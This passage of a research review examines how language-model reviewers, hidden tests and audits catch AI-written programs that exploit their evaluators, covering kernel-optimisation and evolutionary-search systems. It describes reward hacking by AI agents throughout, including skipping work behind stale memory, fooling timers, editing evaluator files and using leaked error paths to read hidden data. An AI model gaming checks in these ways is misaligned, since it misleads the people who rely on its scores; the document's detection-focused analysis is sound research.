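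The flag rate was twice as high when agents could consult past trials, though with two runs per condition the difference may be chance. One possible reason is that agents picked up tricks from the explanations stored in the database, but Ishibashi and colleagues don't test this. Barring a program from parent selection wouldn't stop agents from learning its tricks if its description remained available, and they don't say whether it did.

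### Capability or access to the evaluator?

The reviewer flagged many programs from gpt-5.2-codex and none from gpt-5.1-codex-mini, and Ishibashi and colleagues conclude from this that more capable models produce more exploits. But the smaller model was reviewing its own work, so its count would still be zero if it had written exploits and failed to recognise them.

The unreviewed runs are partial evidence against this objection. The smaller model's highest recorded scores were 2.63598 and 2.63586, so it produced no exploits with impossible scores in those runs. The two models behaved differently in this experiment, at least in that respect. But the comparison covers only two models and one task. Candidates within a run also share ancestors, so the smaller model's 376 unflagged programs are closer to four independent observations than to 376.

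Another possible explanation is that Vesper's agents edited the evaluation code. They have unrestricted access to their working copy, and the branch it comes from includes that code. In the same paper's OpenEvolve runs, the same model, gpt-5.2-codex, wrote code in single replies and couldn't open or edit files. Those runs generated an average of 1,510 candidates each but produced no impossible scores, and the highest recorded score was 2.54142. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that capable agents may modify the evaluation infrastructure, but they don't explain how the scores above 10¹⁰ arose or whether Vesper restores a clean evaluator before scoring.

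*Harmony Harness* (2026) shows what can happen without that precaution. It describes a search that evolves the software surrounding an AI agent. The search normally runs each evaluation in an isolated container and restores protected files. In a deliberate test without either safeguard, the agent immediately targeted the file containing the evaluator, and the run reported 100% on every measure. If something similar happened in Vesper, keeping the evaluator out of the agents' reach would have prevented the worst exploits, whichever model wrote the code. Oved and colleagues could use circle packing as a control in their study of exploits because their evaluator validates the packings it receives.

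Weaker models sometimes appear to exploit evaluators more than stronger ones do. *Frontis-MA1* reports exploits during reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, particularly from the smaller models in its early experiments. One model shuffled a task's sample answer file and submitted it as a solution. A weak model may resort to a trick because it can't do the task, while a strong one may be better at finding tricks. Whether more capable models exploit more could therefore depend on how hard the task is and how well the evaluator is protected.

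Larger studies show how much results can vary between settings. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compared 30 search designs with equal budgets on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs, and found that no design was reliably best. Oved and colleagues ran each condition 40 times, compared with Vesper's two. Neither study tested reviewers, but together they give little reason to expect that a result from two runs on one problem will hold elsewhere.

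### The cost of reading every candidate

For gpt-5.2-codex, review reduced the number of candidates by about a quarter both with access to past trials (from 742 to 568) and without it (from 452 to 338).

The average number of tokens per candidate rose by 16,300 and 29,200 respectively, and by 13,500 and 30,500 for the smaller model. If the reviewer accounts for the whole increase, one review used roughly 14,000 to 31,000 tokens.

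How much review adds to a search's token use, in relative terms, depends on how many tokens the search already uses to write each program. The smaller model used about 370,000 to 450,000 tokens per candidate without review, so review added only 3% to 8%. A search that makes single calls to a model uses far fewer tokens. OpenEvolve used 24,000 to 27,000 per candidate in Ishibashi and colleagues' experiment, and Oved and colleagues measured 16,000 to 39,000 across their methods and tasks. Adding Vesper's reviewer to such a search could roughly double its token use, which makes a shorter review with a single prompt more attractive.

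Token counts also overstate the cost of review, because the reviewer was the cheaper model. Ishibashi and colleagues estimate average prices of $9.77 per million tokens for gpt-5.2-codex and $1.05 for gpt-5.1-codex-mini. At those prices, writing a candidate without access to past trials cost about 88 cents, and reviewing it cost about 3 cents. Their table lists $391 for every Vesper condition with gpt-5.2-codex, which is 40 million tokens at the higher price. If the reviewer's tokens were counted at the lower price, the reviewed runs would have cost roughly $305 to $310. If the runs had been given equal budgets in dollars instead of tokens, review would have reduced the number of candidates by about 3%.

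Reviewed runs with gpt-5.2-codex also took longer than unreviewed ones, despite producing fewer programs. They took 14.5 hours against 10.4 with access to past trials, and 20.0 against 17.1 without. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the reviewer, because in one pair of conditions with the smaller model the reviewed runs were shorter, at 4.9 hours against 9.3.

Much of the reading may have been unnecessary. Vesper's population has room for only 25 programs, while each gpt-5.2-codex run produced hundreds. A candidate that scores too low to enter the population can't become a parent, even if it contains an exploit. Reviewing only the candidates that would otherwise enter could give the same protection with fewer tokens.

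## Reviewing code before it runs or when its score jumps

Vesper's reviewer reads every candidate after the evaluator has scored it. A 2025 kernel-writing system from Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, saves hardware time by having language models read and rate each kernel before it runs, then sending only the best-rated half to a graphics processor. CUDA-L1, another kernel-writing system from 2025, runs every kernel but reduces model calls by using a reviewer only when a score rises sharply.

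### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI developed its reviewers in response to an embarrassing episode. In February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented an evolutionary search that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors. The paper reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own code on 186 of KernelBench's 250 problems. The company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times on common operations, according to Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

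A Twitter user who tested the kernels then discovered that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a small percentage of cases, the exploit let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Lange and colleagues had already tested their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked through the kernels for exploitative code. Sakana AI apologised, acknowledged that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and promised a revised paper.

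The exploit may have resembled a trick that Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists as common on the benchmark. The evaluator computes the right answer with PyTorch and then reads the kernel's output from the same region of memory. A kernel that does nothing can pass because the right answer is still in that memory. Halfacree also mentions early results that Sakana AI threw out because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

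In a September follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the search on 200 KernelBench problems. The average speedup was 3.13 but fell to 1.49 once they excluded problems with exploitable flaws. They built a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values. They also added reviewers to the search.

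### Three votes before the hardware test

In each round, several language models write eight kernels between them. Three reviewers then read the problem description and the code of each kernel. One judges whether the code will compile, another whether it stays within the memory it may use, and the third whether its results will match the reference. All three are OpenAI's o4-mini on a low reasoning setting, with different prompts. Each gives a yes or no, and the kernel's score is the number of yes votes:

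s = v(compilation) + v(memory) + v(numerical), where each v is 0 or 1.

The four kernels with the highest scores run on the hardware. Because there is no minimum score, exactly four run whether the reviewers reject all eight or give all eight three votes. The reviewers' votes determine which kernels get hardware time, but the reviewers can't bar a particular kernel from the search.

Review saves time. Writing the kernels and reviewing them each take about a minute and a half, and compiling, testing and timing four kernels on four processors takes another six minutes. If those last steps took twice as long for eight kernels, a round without review would last about 13.5 minutes instead of 9. A whole search costs about $4 to $5 per problem in model calls, and the reviewers account for a substantial but smaller part of that.

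Good prompts were hard to write by hand, so Lange and colleagues automated the job. For each reviewer, they assembled a balanced set of 30 correct and faulty kernels. Another copy of o4-mini, on a high reasoning setting, wrote a prompt, and the reviewer used it to judge the kernels. The prompt-writing model then received a summary of the mistakes and revised the prompt, for up to 20 rounds. The resulting prompts are long and specific. The compilation prompt tells the reviewer to imitate Nvidia's compiler step by step, and the numerical prompt tells it to trace the first and last active threads through the whole calculation.

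The tuned reviewers reached accuracies of 0.82 for compilation, 0.80 for memory access and 0.73 for numerical correctness, where guessing would give 0.5. With only 30 kernels, these figures are rough, and an observed accuracy of 0.73 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 0.56 to 0.86. The figures also appear to come from the kernels used for tuning, which would inflate them, although Lange and colleagues report that the prompts generalized to about 20 new kernels and to other models. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the reviewers' errors are mostly accepting bad kernels or rejecting good ones.

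Even so, the filter seems to help. The share of valid kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85% among those that compute a network's output (as opposed to the gradients used in training). Most of the improvement came from catching code that would not compile. Some of the improvement may be indirect, since a search with more working kernels has better examples to put in its prompts.

### Correct code can still be an exploit

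Lange and colleagues say they added reviewers partly to detect exploits, but none of the three prompts mentions cheating, timing or the evaluator. The prompts are for checking whether the code is correct, which only partly overlaps with checking whether it exploits the evaluator.

The reviewers could do well where the two overlap. The numerical prompt requires proof that the kernel writes every output element exactly once. A kernel that does nothing and relies on values left in memory fails that test, though the evaluator might pass it.

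Other exploits return the right answer. A kernel that does its work on a hidden stream computes everything correctly and deceives only the clock. Another example comes from the KernelBench runs in the same paper. The problem applies a convolution, averages the result over all channels, and passes the average through softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Here the list has only one entry, x, so the result is

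softmax(x) = eˣ / eˣ = 1,

whatever the input. The kernel contains loops for the convolution but ignores their result and writes a constant. It appeared to run 124 times faster than PyTorch. Its output is right for every input, so an accurate correctness reviewer would pass it. The mistake is in the problem, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has since repaired tasks of this kind.

Lange and colleagues also classify a 51-fold speedup as cheating because the PyTorch baseline is inefficient. The kernel multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix, the same problem on which CUDA-L1 gained a factor of 64. Their classification seems too strict. The speedup is weak evidence of skill at writing kernels, but the kernel does the whole task, and anyone who replaced the slow code with it would get the benefit.

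The filter might favour some exploits. A kernel that skips most of the work has fewer places for a bug, so it could get three votes more easily than an ambitiously optimised kernel that does all the work. Lange and colleagues don't report how exploits fared in the voting.

### A reviewer for suspicious jumps

CUDA-L1 uses reinforcement learning, with prompts like those of an evolutionary search. When a kernel's reward makes what Li and colleagues call a "significant leap", the language model DeepSeek-R1 reads the code and decides whether it contains an exploit. The system adds the three most similar cases from a database of past exploits to DeepSeek-R1's prompt. Each newly detected kind of exploit goes into the database during training.

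Li and colleagues don't say how large a leap has to be. As a separate precaution against faulty measurements, they time a kernel again on another processor of the same type if it appears more than three times as fast as the reference or more than doubles the previous best. They accept the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This removes random glitches but not exploits, since a kernel that does work the timer doesn't measure will do so on any processor.

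DeepSeek-R1 identified exploits "over 60% of the time", so it missed them up to 40% of the time. The figure seems to refer to the kinds of exploit the project had already found. Li and colleagues don't report how many cases it covers or how many legitimate kernels the model flagged.

With so many misses likely, the system also limits how much any one kernel can influence training. It standardises each reward r and clips the result:

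z = (r − μ) / σ

r(smooth) = min(max(z, −k), k), with k = 1.5,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Li and colleagues chose 1.5 because a 1.5-fold speedup is already a significant achievement. But k applies to standardised rewards, so it is a number of standard deviations, not a speedup.

Suppose rewards have averaged 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the model writes four new kernels. Three are legitimate, and the fourth seems to run 18 times faster because of an exploit. The training algorithm standardises the rewards again within the group of four. A positive standardised reward makes the model more likely to write similar code, and a negative one makes it less likely.

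| Speedup | Standardised | Clipped | Training signal with clipping | Training signal without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.43 | −0.63 |
| 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.39 | −0.58 |
| 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| 18 (exploit) | 41.5 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 1.73 |

Without clipping, the exploit raises the group average so much that training discourages even the best honest kernel. With clipping, training no longer discourages that kernel, but it still encourages the exploit more than any of the three honest ones. Training would treat a genuine 18-fold improvement exactly the same way. If the three honest kernels had all scored the same, clipping would have changed nothing, because the second standardisation would have restored the gap.

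An evolutionary search could use the trigger and the database unchanged, since neither depends on training the model. How much clipping would help depends on how the search selects parents. FunSearch's formula favors a program more the larger its lead in score, so clipping would reduce an exploit's advantage. Vesper selects parents by rank, and a program with a clipped score can still rank first.

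### What each placement can't see

Small gains that a jump-based trigger ignores can add up. If the system compared each program only with its parent, 25 successive gains of 10% would multiply the score by almost 11 without triggering a review. Comparing each program with its last reviewed ancestor would catch this accumulated gain with little extra work.

Reviewing only when the score jumps also gives the reviewer only one good chance to catch an exploit. The jump occurs in the program that introduces the exploit, and its descendants start from the inflated score, so they look unremarkable. If the reviewer misses the exploit in the first program, nothing prompts it to read the others. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) labels "original gaming" and "inherited gaming" separately and excludes both from its final results.

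The same work uses a trigger that flags any kernel whose running time is more than 10% below the least time the hardware would need, regardless of earlier scores. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates such a limit for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's H100 processor. The job takes about 137 billion operations, and the processor can do at most 990 trillion per second, so it needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can overlap with the arithmetic, so the larger figure is the limit. With the 10% margin, the trigger would flag any kernel that finished in less than about 0.124 milliseconds.

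This trigger would also catch descendants that inherit an exploit, because their times would still be impossible. But it would miss an exploit that cuts the time from 0.6 to 0.3 milliseconds, which is still well above the limit. The limit also has to reflect the least work that the task requires, since one calculated for a full matrix multiplication could wrongly flag the fast diagonal kernel.

Sakana AI's reviewers read every kernel before it runs, so review doesn't depend on the size of the gain, but they also have no measurements to alert them to an exploit. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs with reported speedups above 1,000x, in which a kernel could return stored outputs after its first iteration and still pass the correctness checks. A speedup that large would make anyone suspicious, but a reviewer who hasn't seen it has to find the stored outputs in the code.

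Some exploits also depend on what the evaluator does while the program runs. One of CUDA-L1's kernels stored its results under the memory address of the input. If a new input occupied an old address, the kernel returned the old answer, which was occasionally close enough to pass. A reviewer can see the lookup in the source code but can't tell from it whether the evaluator will reuse an address. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark where similar tricks appeared, therefore combines a language-model reviewer with run-time measures. It copies the inputs, controls memory allocation and monitors the number of running threads.

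Only a review done before the code runs can stop a program from running. A candidate that overwrites the evaluator may corrupt the scores of everything tested after it, and flagging it later doesn't correct those scores. To offer this protection, Sakana AI's filter would need a rule for rejecting individual kernels and a reviewer that looks for tampering.

CUDA-L1's database may not help with a new kind of exploit, because the three most similar cases may have nothing to do with it. The reviewer then has to rely on its general judgment, as GPT-5 does when a Triton program fits none of its listed categories. The database grows only when something detects an exploit, so one that the reviewer misses doesn't become an example for later reviews. The stored cases could also lead the reviewer to flag legitimate code, since a kernel that uses a second stream properly will probably resemble the ones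 that used it to get a falsely short timing. GitHub users, not the reviewer, found the kernel that returned a placeholder.

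## Auditing the winning programs after a search

Once a search has finished, only the programs that someone intends to publish or use still need checking. A review at this stage can't undo an exploit's influence on earlier rounds, but it can be thorough because it covers few programs.

Winning programs still need this review even if the setup was checked in advance. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a language model checked each AlphaEvolve user's experiment for known loopholes before the search began, but exploits were still common. One program defined its own type of list and changed what the list's length meant.

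Reading the winners by hand is often impractical. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that keeps every correct kernel in an archive and uses a language model to choose which to develop further. The search found exploits on its own, and the team caught them and added new checks before submitting anything to a public leaderboard. Each winner also needed a person's approval, but the median kernel is about 7,000 lines long, and Qu and colleagues say that agents write such code faster than a person can audit it.

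Zhang and colleagues describe an audit in which language models read the winning kernels. The kernels came from independent attempts rather than evolution, so the audit illustrates a method but doesn't measure how often evolved programs contain exploits.

### Hidden tests before the review

Before any reviewer read the code, each kernel ran on the original test inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel that failed on any of these four versions counted as incorrect. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model had written a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. The negated inputs, which exposed the ReLU kernel, caught the most failures.

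The hidden tests change the values but keep the dimensions, because writing a kernel for one fixed size is normal practice. If a loop is fixed at 64 steps, the compiler can write out all of them in advance and keep the intermediate results in the processor's fastest memory.

Zhang and colleagues also made PyTorch harder to beat by letting it use TF32, a setting that speeds up matrix multiplication but slightly reduces precision. The audit covered 453 winning kernels that passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch.

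Zhang and colleagues tested seven models but say that the 453 kernels came from five. The percentages on their leaderboard imply about 760 such kernels for all seven models, and at least 500 for any five. Some fast kernels therefore seem to have gone unreviewed.

### Two reviewers, one set of instructions

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 reviewed every kernel separately. Each received the PyTorch reference, the kernel's source code and its measured speed and memory use. They chose from five labels: legitimate, speed hack, memory hack, speed and memory hack, or uncertain. They also had to describe the pattern, explain the verdict and suggest a fix.

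Both followed the same instructions to check that the kernel performed every operation in the reference, that any algebraic shortcut was valid, and that the code would work for arbitrary inputs, not only the shapes and values in the test. The definition of a speed hack included any speedup that came from incorrect output, so an unintentional bug could get the same label as a deliberate trick.

| Verdict | Kernels |
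|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 6 |
| Flagged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 only | 8 |
| Flagged by GPT-5.5 only | 34 |
| Flagged by neither | 405 |

The reviewers agreed on 411 of the 453 kernels, or 91%. This sounds impressive, but both flagged so few kernels that chance alone would produce 89% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

κ = (0.907 − 0.886) / (1 − 0.886) ≈ 0.18.

The two reviewers agreed that most kernels were fine, but rarely on which ones were not.

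Zhang and colleagues then examined the six kernels that both had flagged. They judged four to be genuine exploits and two to be legitimate.

### A wrong answer that passed every test

One of the four was a kernel by the model Kimi K2.6 that ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch. The task was to compute the average hinge loss, a measure of classification error, from a square table of predictions p and a list of labels t, each either 1 or −1. The reference matches the labels to the columns of the table:

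L = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, 1 − pᵢⱼ tⱼ), with n = 32,768.

The kernel used tᵢ instead of tⱼ, so it matched the labels to the rows rather than the columns. If both rows of a 2 × 2 table are (0.9, 0.1) and the labels are 1 and −1, the reference gives 0.6 and the kernel gives 1.

On the test data the two formulas almost coincide. The predictions are random numbers between 0 and 1, so 1 − pt is never negative and the loss is simply 1 minus the average of pt. Every column of predictions averages about one half, and so does every row. Either way, the loss comes out at about

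1 − t̄/2,

where t̄ is the average label. With more than a billion predictions, the typical gap between the two results is only about 0.00001, and the evaluator tolerated errors of 0.001.

The hidden tests didn't help. Scaled predictions are still random and unrelated to the labels. Negation was even less useful, because the labels are stored as floating-point numbers and the test negates them along with the predictions. The two minus signs cancel, so the negated test repeats the original one.

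Both reviewers found the wrong index by reading the code. *KernelAudit* (2026), a study of kernel evaluators, likewise finds that checking only outputs leaves violations in the implementation unresolved.

It is less clear that the model was cheating. In a typical classification task each row is one example with one label, so a programmer might expect the kernel's version. Most of the speed probably came from not storing the full table of intermediate results, and a correct kernel could do the same. Zhang and colleagues first explain the case as a statistical coincidence and later as the model exploiting its knowledge that the inputs were positive. The arithmetic supports the first explanation.

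### Doubtful verdicts

Another of the four supposed exploits looks largely legitimate. The task was to compute a cumulative product, in which each output entry is the product of all the inputs up to that point in the row. GPT-5.5's kernel filled the output with zeros, then multiplied along each row until the running product reached exactly zero. The kernel was 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

The product reaches zero quickly because the test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. Their natural logarithms average −1, so the product of m of them is typically around e⁻ᵐ. The smallest positive number the 32-bit format can hold is about e⁻¹⁰³, so the computer rounds the product to zero after about a hundred of the 32,768 numbers.

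Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the kernel because it wrongly concluded that inputs of 1 or larger would leave zeros in the wrong places. The loop stops early only when the product reaches zero, which never happens with such inputs. Stopping there is safe if the remaining inputs are finite, because zero times any finite number is zero. GPT-5.5's objection was much narrower and correct. It said the result would be wrong if an infinity or an invalid value came after a zero.

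The kernel is therefore correct for all finite inputs, though its speed depends on the test numbers being small. This dependence might count as an exploit of the timing test. Timing the kernel on numbers close to 1 could help settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues measured speed only on the original inputs.

Tripling the inputs changes the average logarithm to ln 3 − 1 ≈ 0.1, so the product grows until it overflows, although they also write that it shrinks to zero on all four versions of the inputs. In a footnote, they report dropping the tripled inputs for a problem with the same number as this one because the PyTorch reference gave infinite or invalid results, so the kernel had apparently passed three hidden tests rather than four.

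The other two supposed exploits are also debatable. One kernel had to normalise a vector made of 32 pieces, each of length 1, and divided by √32 instead of calculating the vector's length. This is exact unless a piece is zero. The other kernel gained 2% by starting a neural network's memory at zero, where the reference starts it at random. Zhang and colleagues call that case borderline. Only the hinge-loss kernel computes something clearly wrong on ordinary inputs.

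The false alarms came more simply from instructions that told both reviewers to require correctness for shapes other than the problem's. One kernel combined several operations on 64 channels of data and had the number 64 written into a loop. Both reviewers flagged it because it would ignore any channels beyond the 64th, even though the problem always has 64 channels and the hidden tests kept dimensions fixed to allow this kind of code. The second false alarm was also about a fixed loop length. Adding a second reviewer does not protect against a mistake in instructions that both reviewers share.

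### What the audit left unchecked

Zhang and colleagues treated a kernel as a possible exploit only if both reviewers flagged it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone flagged eight others, which the paper describes as incorrect algebraic simplifications whose errors happened to stay within the tolerance. These are speed hacks by the definition in the reviewers' instructions. Adding them to the four accepted cases would raise the total to 12, or from 0.9% to 2.6% of the kernels.

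The 34 kernels that only GPT-5.5 flagged mostly involved edge cases, such as a maximum function that ignores invalid values where PyTorch passes them on. Zhang and colleagues consider these cases arguable and not deliberate. Many users would never notice the difference, but someone who relies on invalid values to detect a failed calculation would.

Requiring reviewers to agree makes sense when nobody can check their flags. Here the reviewers flagged only 48 kernels between them, so a person could have checked each one and recorded whether it was an exploit, a bug or an acceptable shortcut.

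Zhang and colleagues report no manual check of the 405 kernels that neither reviewer flagged. They take the low number of agreed flags as a sign that the hidden tests catch the vast majority of exploits that depend on the input values, but both reviewers could have missed some exploits. If someone had read a random sample of 100 of these kernels and found no exploits, they could have been 95% confident that no more than about ten of the 405 contained one.

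### Writing the kernels again without the test inputs

Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt for the four kernels they judged to be exploits. They removed the exact dimensions, other settings and the code that generates the test inputs. The model saw only the PyTorch program and a description of each input's structure, such as its having a batch, a sequence and a feature dimension. The evaluator stayed the same. None of the new kernels had the original problem, and the new cumulative product kernel used a general-purpose algorithm.

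This is a sensible precaution, but four cases are weak evidence that it works. A model that writes a kernel again may avoid an earlier mistake by luck, and Zhang and colleagues don't report what happened when they repeated the original prompt, or how fast the new kernels ran. Hiding the dimensions could make kernels slower, since the compiler can no longer optimize for a fixed size. Zhang and colleagues didn't extend the method to the whole benchmark because someone has to write the input descriptions by hand.

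In an evolutionary search, rewriting the winning program may not be enough, because its parents and many other programs in the database may contain the same exploit.

### Tracing an exploit to one edit

Unlike independent attempts, an evolutionary search can record each program's ancestors, so an auditor who finds an exploit in the winner can trace it back to the edit that introduced it. That edit may be very small. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, one false score came from deleting the five characters "[-k:]", which had limited a list to its last k entries. Without them, the program kept every token.

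*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) introduces EvoTrace, a collection of 121 such records from four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. EvoTrace stores the full source code, parent, prompt and evaluator output for each of its 10,672 programs.

These records suggest that tracing a winning program's history could take little work. A run produced about 100 programs, but the chain from the starting program to the best one typically had only six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks, so a reviewer could read every edit in it. Longer searches may need a different approach, since the path to one of Qu and colleagues' kernels had 270 steps. If the first program on that path passed a new test and the last one failed because of an exploit, a binary search would need about nine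 tests to find an edit that introduced the exploit.

An edit that adds an exploit might not be the first to introduce it, because deleted code often returns. In a typical EvoTrace run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five rounds earlier. An exploit could return the same way, so an auditor should search the whole history for the suspicious lines.

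The parent may not be the source either, because prompts often include other programs as examples and programs can move between islands. In *AgenticEvolve*, where agents can read programs from other islands, 36 of the 215 submissions that followed such a read contained code identical to a program the agent had just read. An auditor therefore needs to know what was in the model's context as well as which program it edited, which is one reason EvoTrace keeps the prompts.

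### Model-written labels for edits

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model, deepseek-chat, label each edit with one or more of nine types, such as changing a numerical setting, replacing the core algorithm, fixing a bug, removing code or adding an outside library. The model also marked lines as the likely cause of the change in score, which is close to what an auditor wants to know.

To check the model's labels, the first author labelled 200 edits without seeing them. The author and the model gave identical labels for 74.5% of the edits, and the average kappa across the nine types was 0.77. Agreement was poor for outside libraries, which matters for security because a new import can give a program access to files or other processes. The sample came from only three of the 121 runs, and the first author had drafted the original list of types. The reported agreement doesn't cover the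 marked lines.

None of the nine edit types covers exploits. The "efficiency" type means that the program does the same job with fewer resources, so a model that failed to notice skipped work could easily label an exploit as "efficiency". Adding a tenth type for exploits would be simple, but testing it would take a different sample, because if 1% of edits introduced an exploit, a random sample of 200 would contain about two.

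EvoTrace also supports checks that don't depend on labels. Pelleriti and colleagues took the successive best programs from runs on programming-contest problems and rescored them on the contest's private tests. In 9 of 30 cases, the final program did better than the starting program on the public tests but worse on the private ones. An auditor who has both scores for every step can find the edit where they began to diverge and pass it to a reviewer. Many of these edits may contain no trick and suit the public tests only by chance.

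Their software can also remove part of a program and rerun the evaluator, which would show whether a suspicious line caused a gain in score. Removing a genuine improvement would also erase the gain, so someone still has to judge whether the line is legitimate.

### Exploits that the winning program doesn't show

Sometimes the record contains evidence that the final code doesn't. In one of *AgenticEvolve*'s tasks, the search had to recover an equation for the growth of a population P over time t:

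dP/dt = P(a + bP + c sin ωt).

The evaluator could fit a, b and c, but usually settled on the wrong value of the frequency ω. In an early run of a version of the system that wasn't allowed to see the data, a program crashed and the error message revealed where the evaluator was stored. Later programs searched that folder, loaded the training data and tested possible frequencies. They put the results in their error messages, which the system passed back to the language model. The correct frequency then spread to the other two islands through migration.

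The researchers discarded the runs of this version, restricted the error messages and ran it again. This time, one island found the frequency, about 0.776, through repeated guesses, reaching 0.77605 on its 107th submission. Both finished equations contain only the number, so a reviewer who saw nothing else could not tell which search had read the data.

A script and human reviewers audited these experiments, without a language model. The script searched the recorded code, outputs and model reasoning for warning signs such as file access or references to folders on the host computer. People then reviewed every item it flagged, along with what the model did next. The records for the equation tasks alone included more than 23,000 programs and analysis scripts, which would have been impractical to read by hand.

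The audit found many attempts to get hidden information but no successful ones in the final runs. In three cases, agents tried to reconstruct hidden test data from their scores, for instance by testing different random seeds. One agent, working on a packing task, claimed to have succeeded, but only 1.1% of its item sizes matched, while guessing among the 81 possible sizes would have matched about 1.2%.

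A language model could help with the step that people did by hand, or look for exploit attempts that the script's patterns didn't cover. *AgenticEvolve* doesn't test either use. Any auditor can also check only what the system saved. For LLM-SR, one of the methods in the comparison, the records contain only the functions extracted from the model's replies, so an auditor can't see what else the model wrote.

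## How often reviewers miss exploits

Researchers need programs with known exploits to measure how many a reviewer misses. A search that uses a reviewer normally produces only a count of flags, because nobody reads the programs that passed. Ishibashi and colleagues report flags for Vesper but do not report misses, and Zhang and colleagues did not check 405 unflagged kernels.

Several benchmarks label exploits, but none of their examples come from an evolutionary search. Good reviewers missed almost none of the known exploits in short contest programs. In one study, the better models missed about a third of the exploits in long records of agents at work.

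### Short contest programs

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agents had ten minutes per problem and could read and edit the tests. A reviewer given the problem statement and the final program then classified the program as an exploit, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic is a shortcut that works for many inputs without solving the problem, such as always answering 0 when the input is large.

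Seven models reviewed 308 programs, half from OpenAI's Codex and half from Anthropic's Claude Code. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests contained errors or rejected some valid answers.

| Reviewer | Misses (unambiguous) | False alarms (unambiguous) | Misses (ambiguous) | False alarms (ambiguous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
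| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5 had one false alarm and no known misses on the unambiguous problems, but this record is based on very few exploits. The paper reports 12 exploits across both kinds of problem, but its breakdown by agent adds up to 11, and only four of those were on unambiguous problems. A reviewer that missed half of all exploits would still catch all four one time in 16.

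GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 exploits (16.7%), both involving a problem with an incorrect test case. The reviewers didn't see the tests, so code written to match the wrong answer may have looked like an honest mistake. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported the same miss rate in a study of longer tasks, along with 4.6% false alarms. With numbers this small, the match is probably a coincidence.

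The human check was also narrow. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 cases that a reviewer or another detection method had picked out. They spot-checked some of the others but don't say how many. An exploit that every method missed would count as legitimate, and every reviewer would be scored as correct for passing it, so the true number of misses could be higher.

Heuristics are a bigger gap. Gabor and colleagues call them misaligned behaviour but don't count them as exploits. In an evolutionary search they would matter just as much, because they score well without doing the task. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 classified 4.5% of Claude Code's programs as exploits and another 21% as heuristics. Three of the heuristics passed every test, and people checked only those.

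### Held-out tests and file checks on the same problems

Gabor and colleagues compared the reviewers with two methods that don't use a language model. For the first, they held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and looked for programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. For the second, they recorded any change to the test files. This comparison includes programs from Google's Gemini CLI, which bring the number of known exploits to 14.

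The held-out tests flagged 14 programs: seven exploits, three heuristics, and four honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an edge case. They missed seven other exploits. Four of these passed every test, and the other three couldn't be flagged because they failed some of the visible tests. Those three would still matter in a search that gives partial credit, where a few hard-coded answers can raise the score.

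The file check found one exploit, in which Gemini edited the testing script to remove its time limit. A reviewer could not have seen this in the final program, which was correct anyway. The check also found at least five cases in which Gemini deleted the script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up.

Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add little when the reviewer is good, though they could serve as a first filter that takes little compute. They expect reviewers to do worse on larger codebases than on contest problems, and cite an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, where this happened.

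### Longer and subtler examples

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a more varied benchmark called TRACE. It contains 517 transcripts of a coding agent working with a user, averaging about 26 messages each. Of these, 268 contain exploits, covering 54 categories from edited tests to misuse of tools, and 249 are legitimate.

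Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the TRACE transcripts and was told to make the exploits subtle. Three software engineers then checked the transcripts and accepted about 81%. They read the legitimate examples as well as the suspicious ones, unlike in *EvilGenie*. But they rejected more of the examples in subjective categories, so TRACE may contain too few borderline cases.

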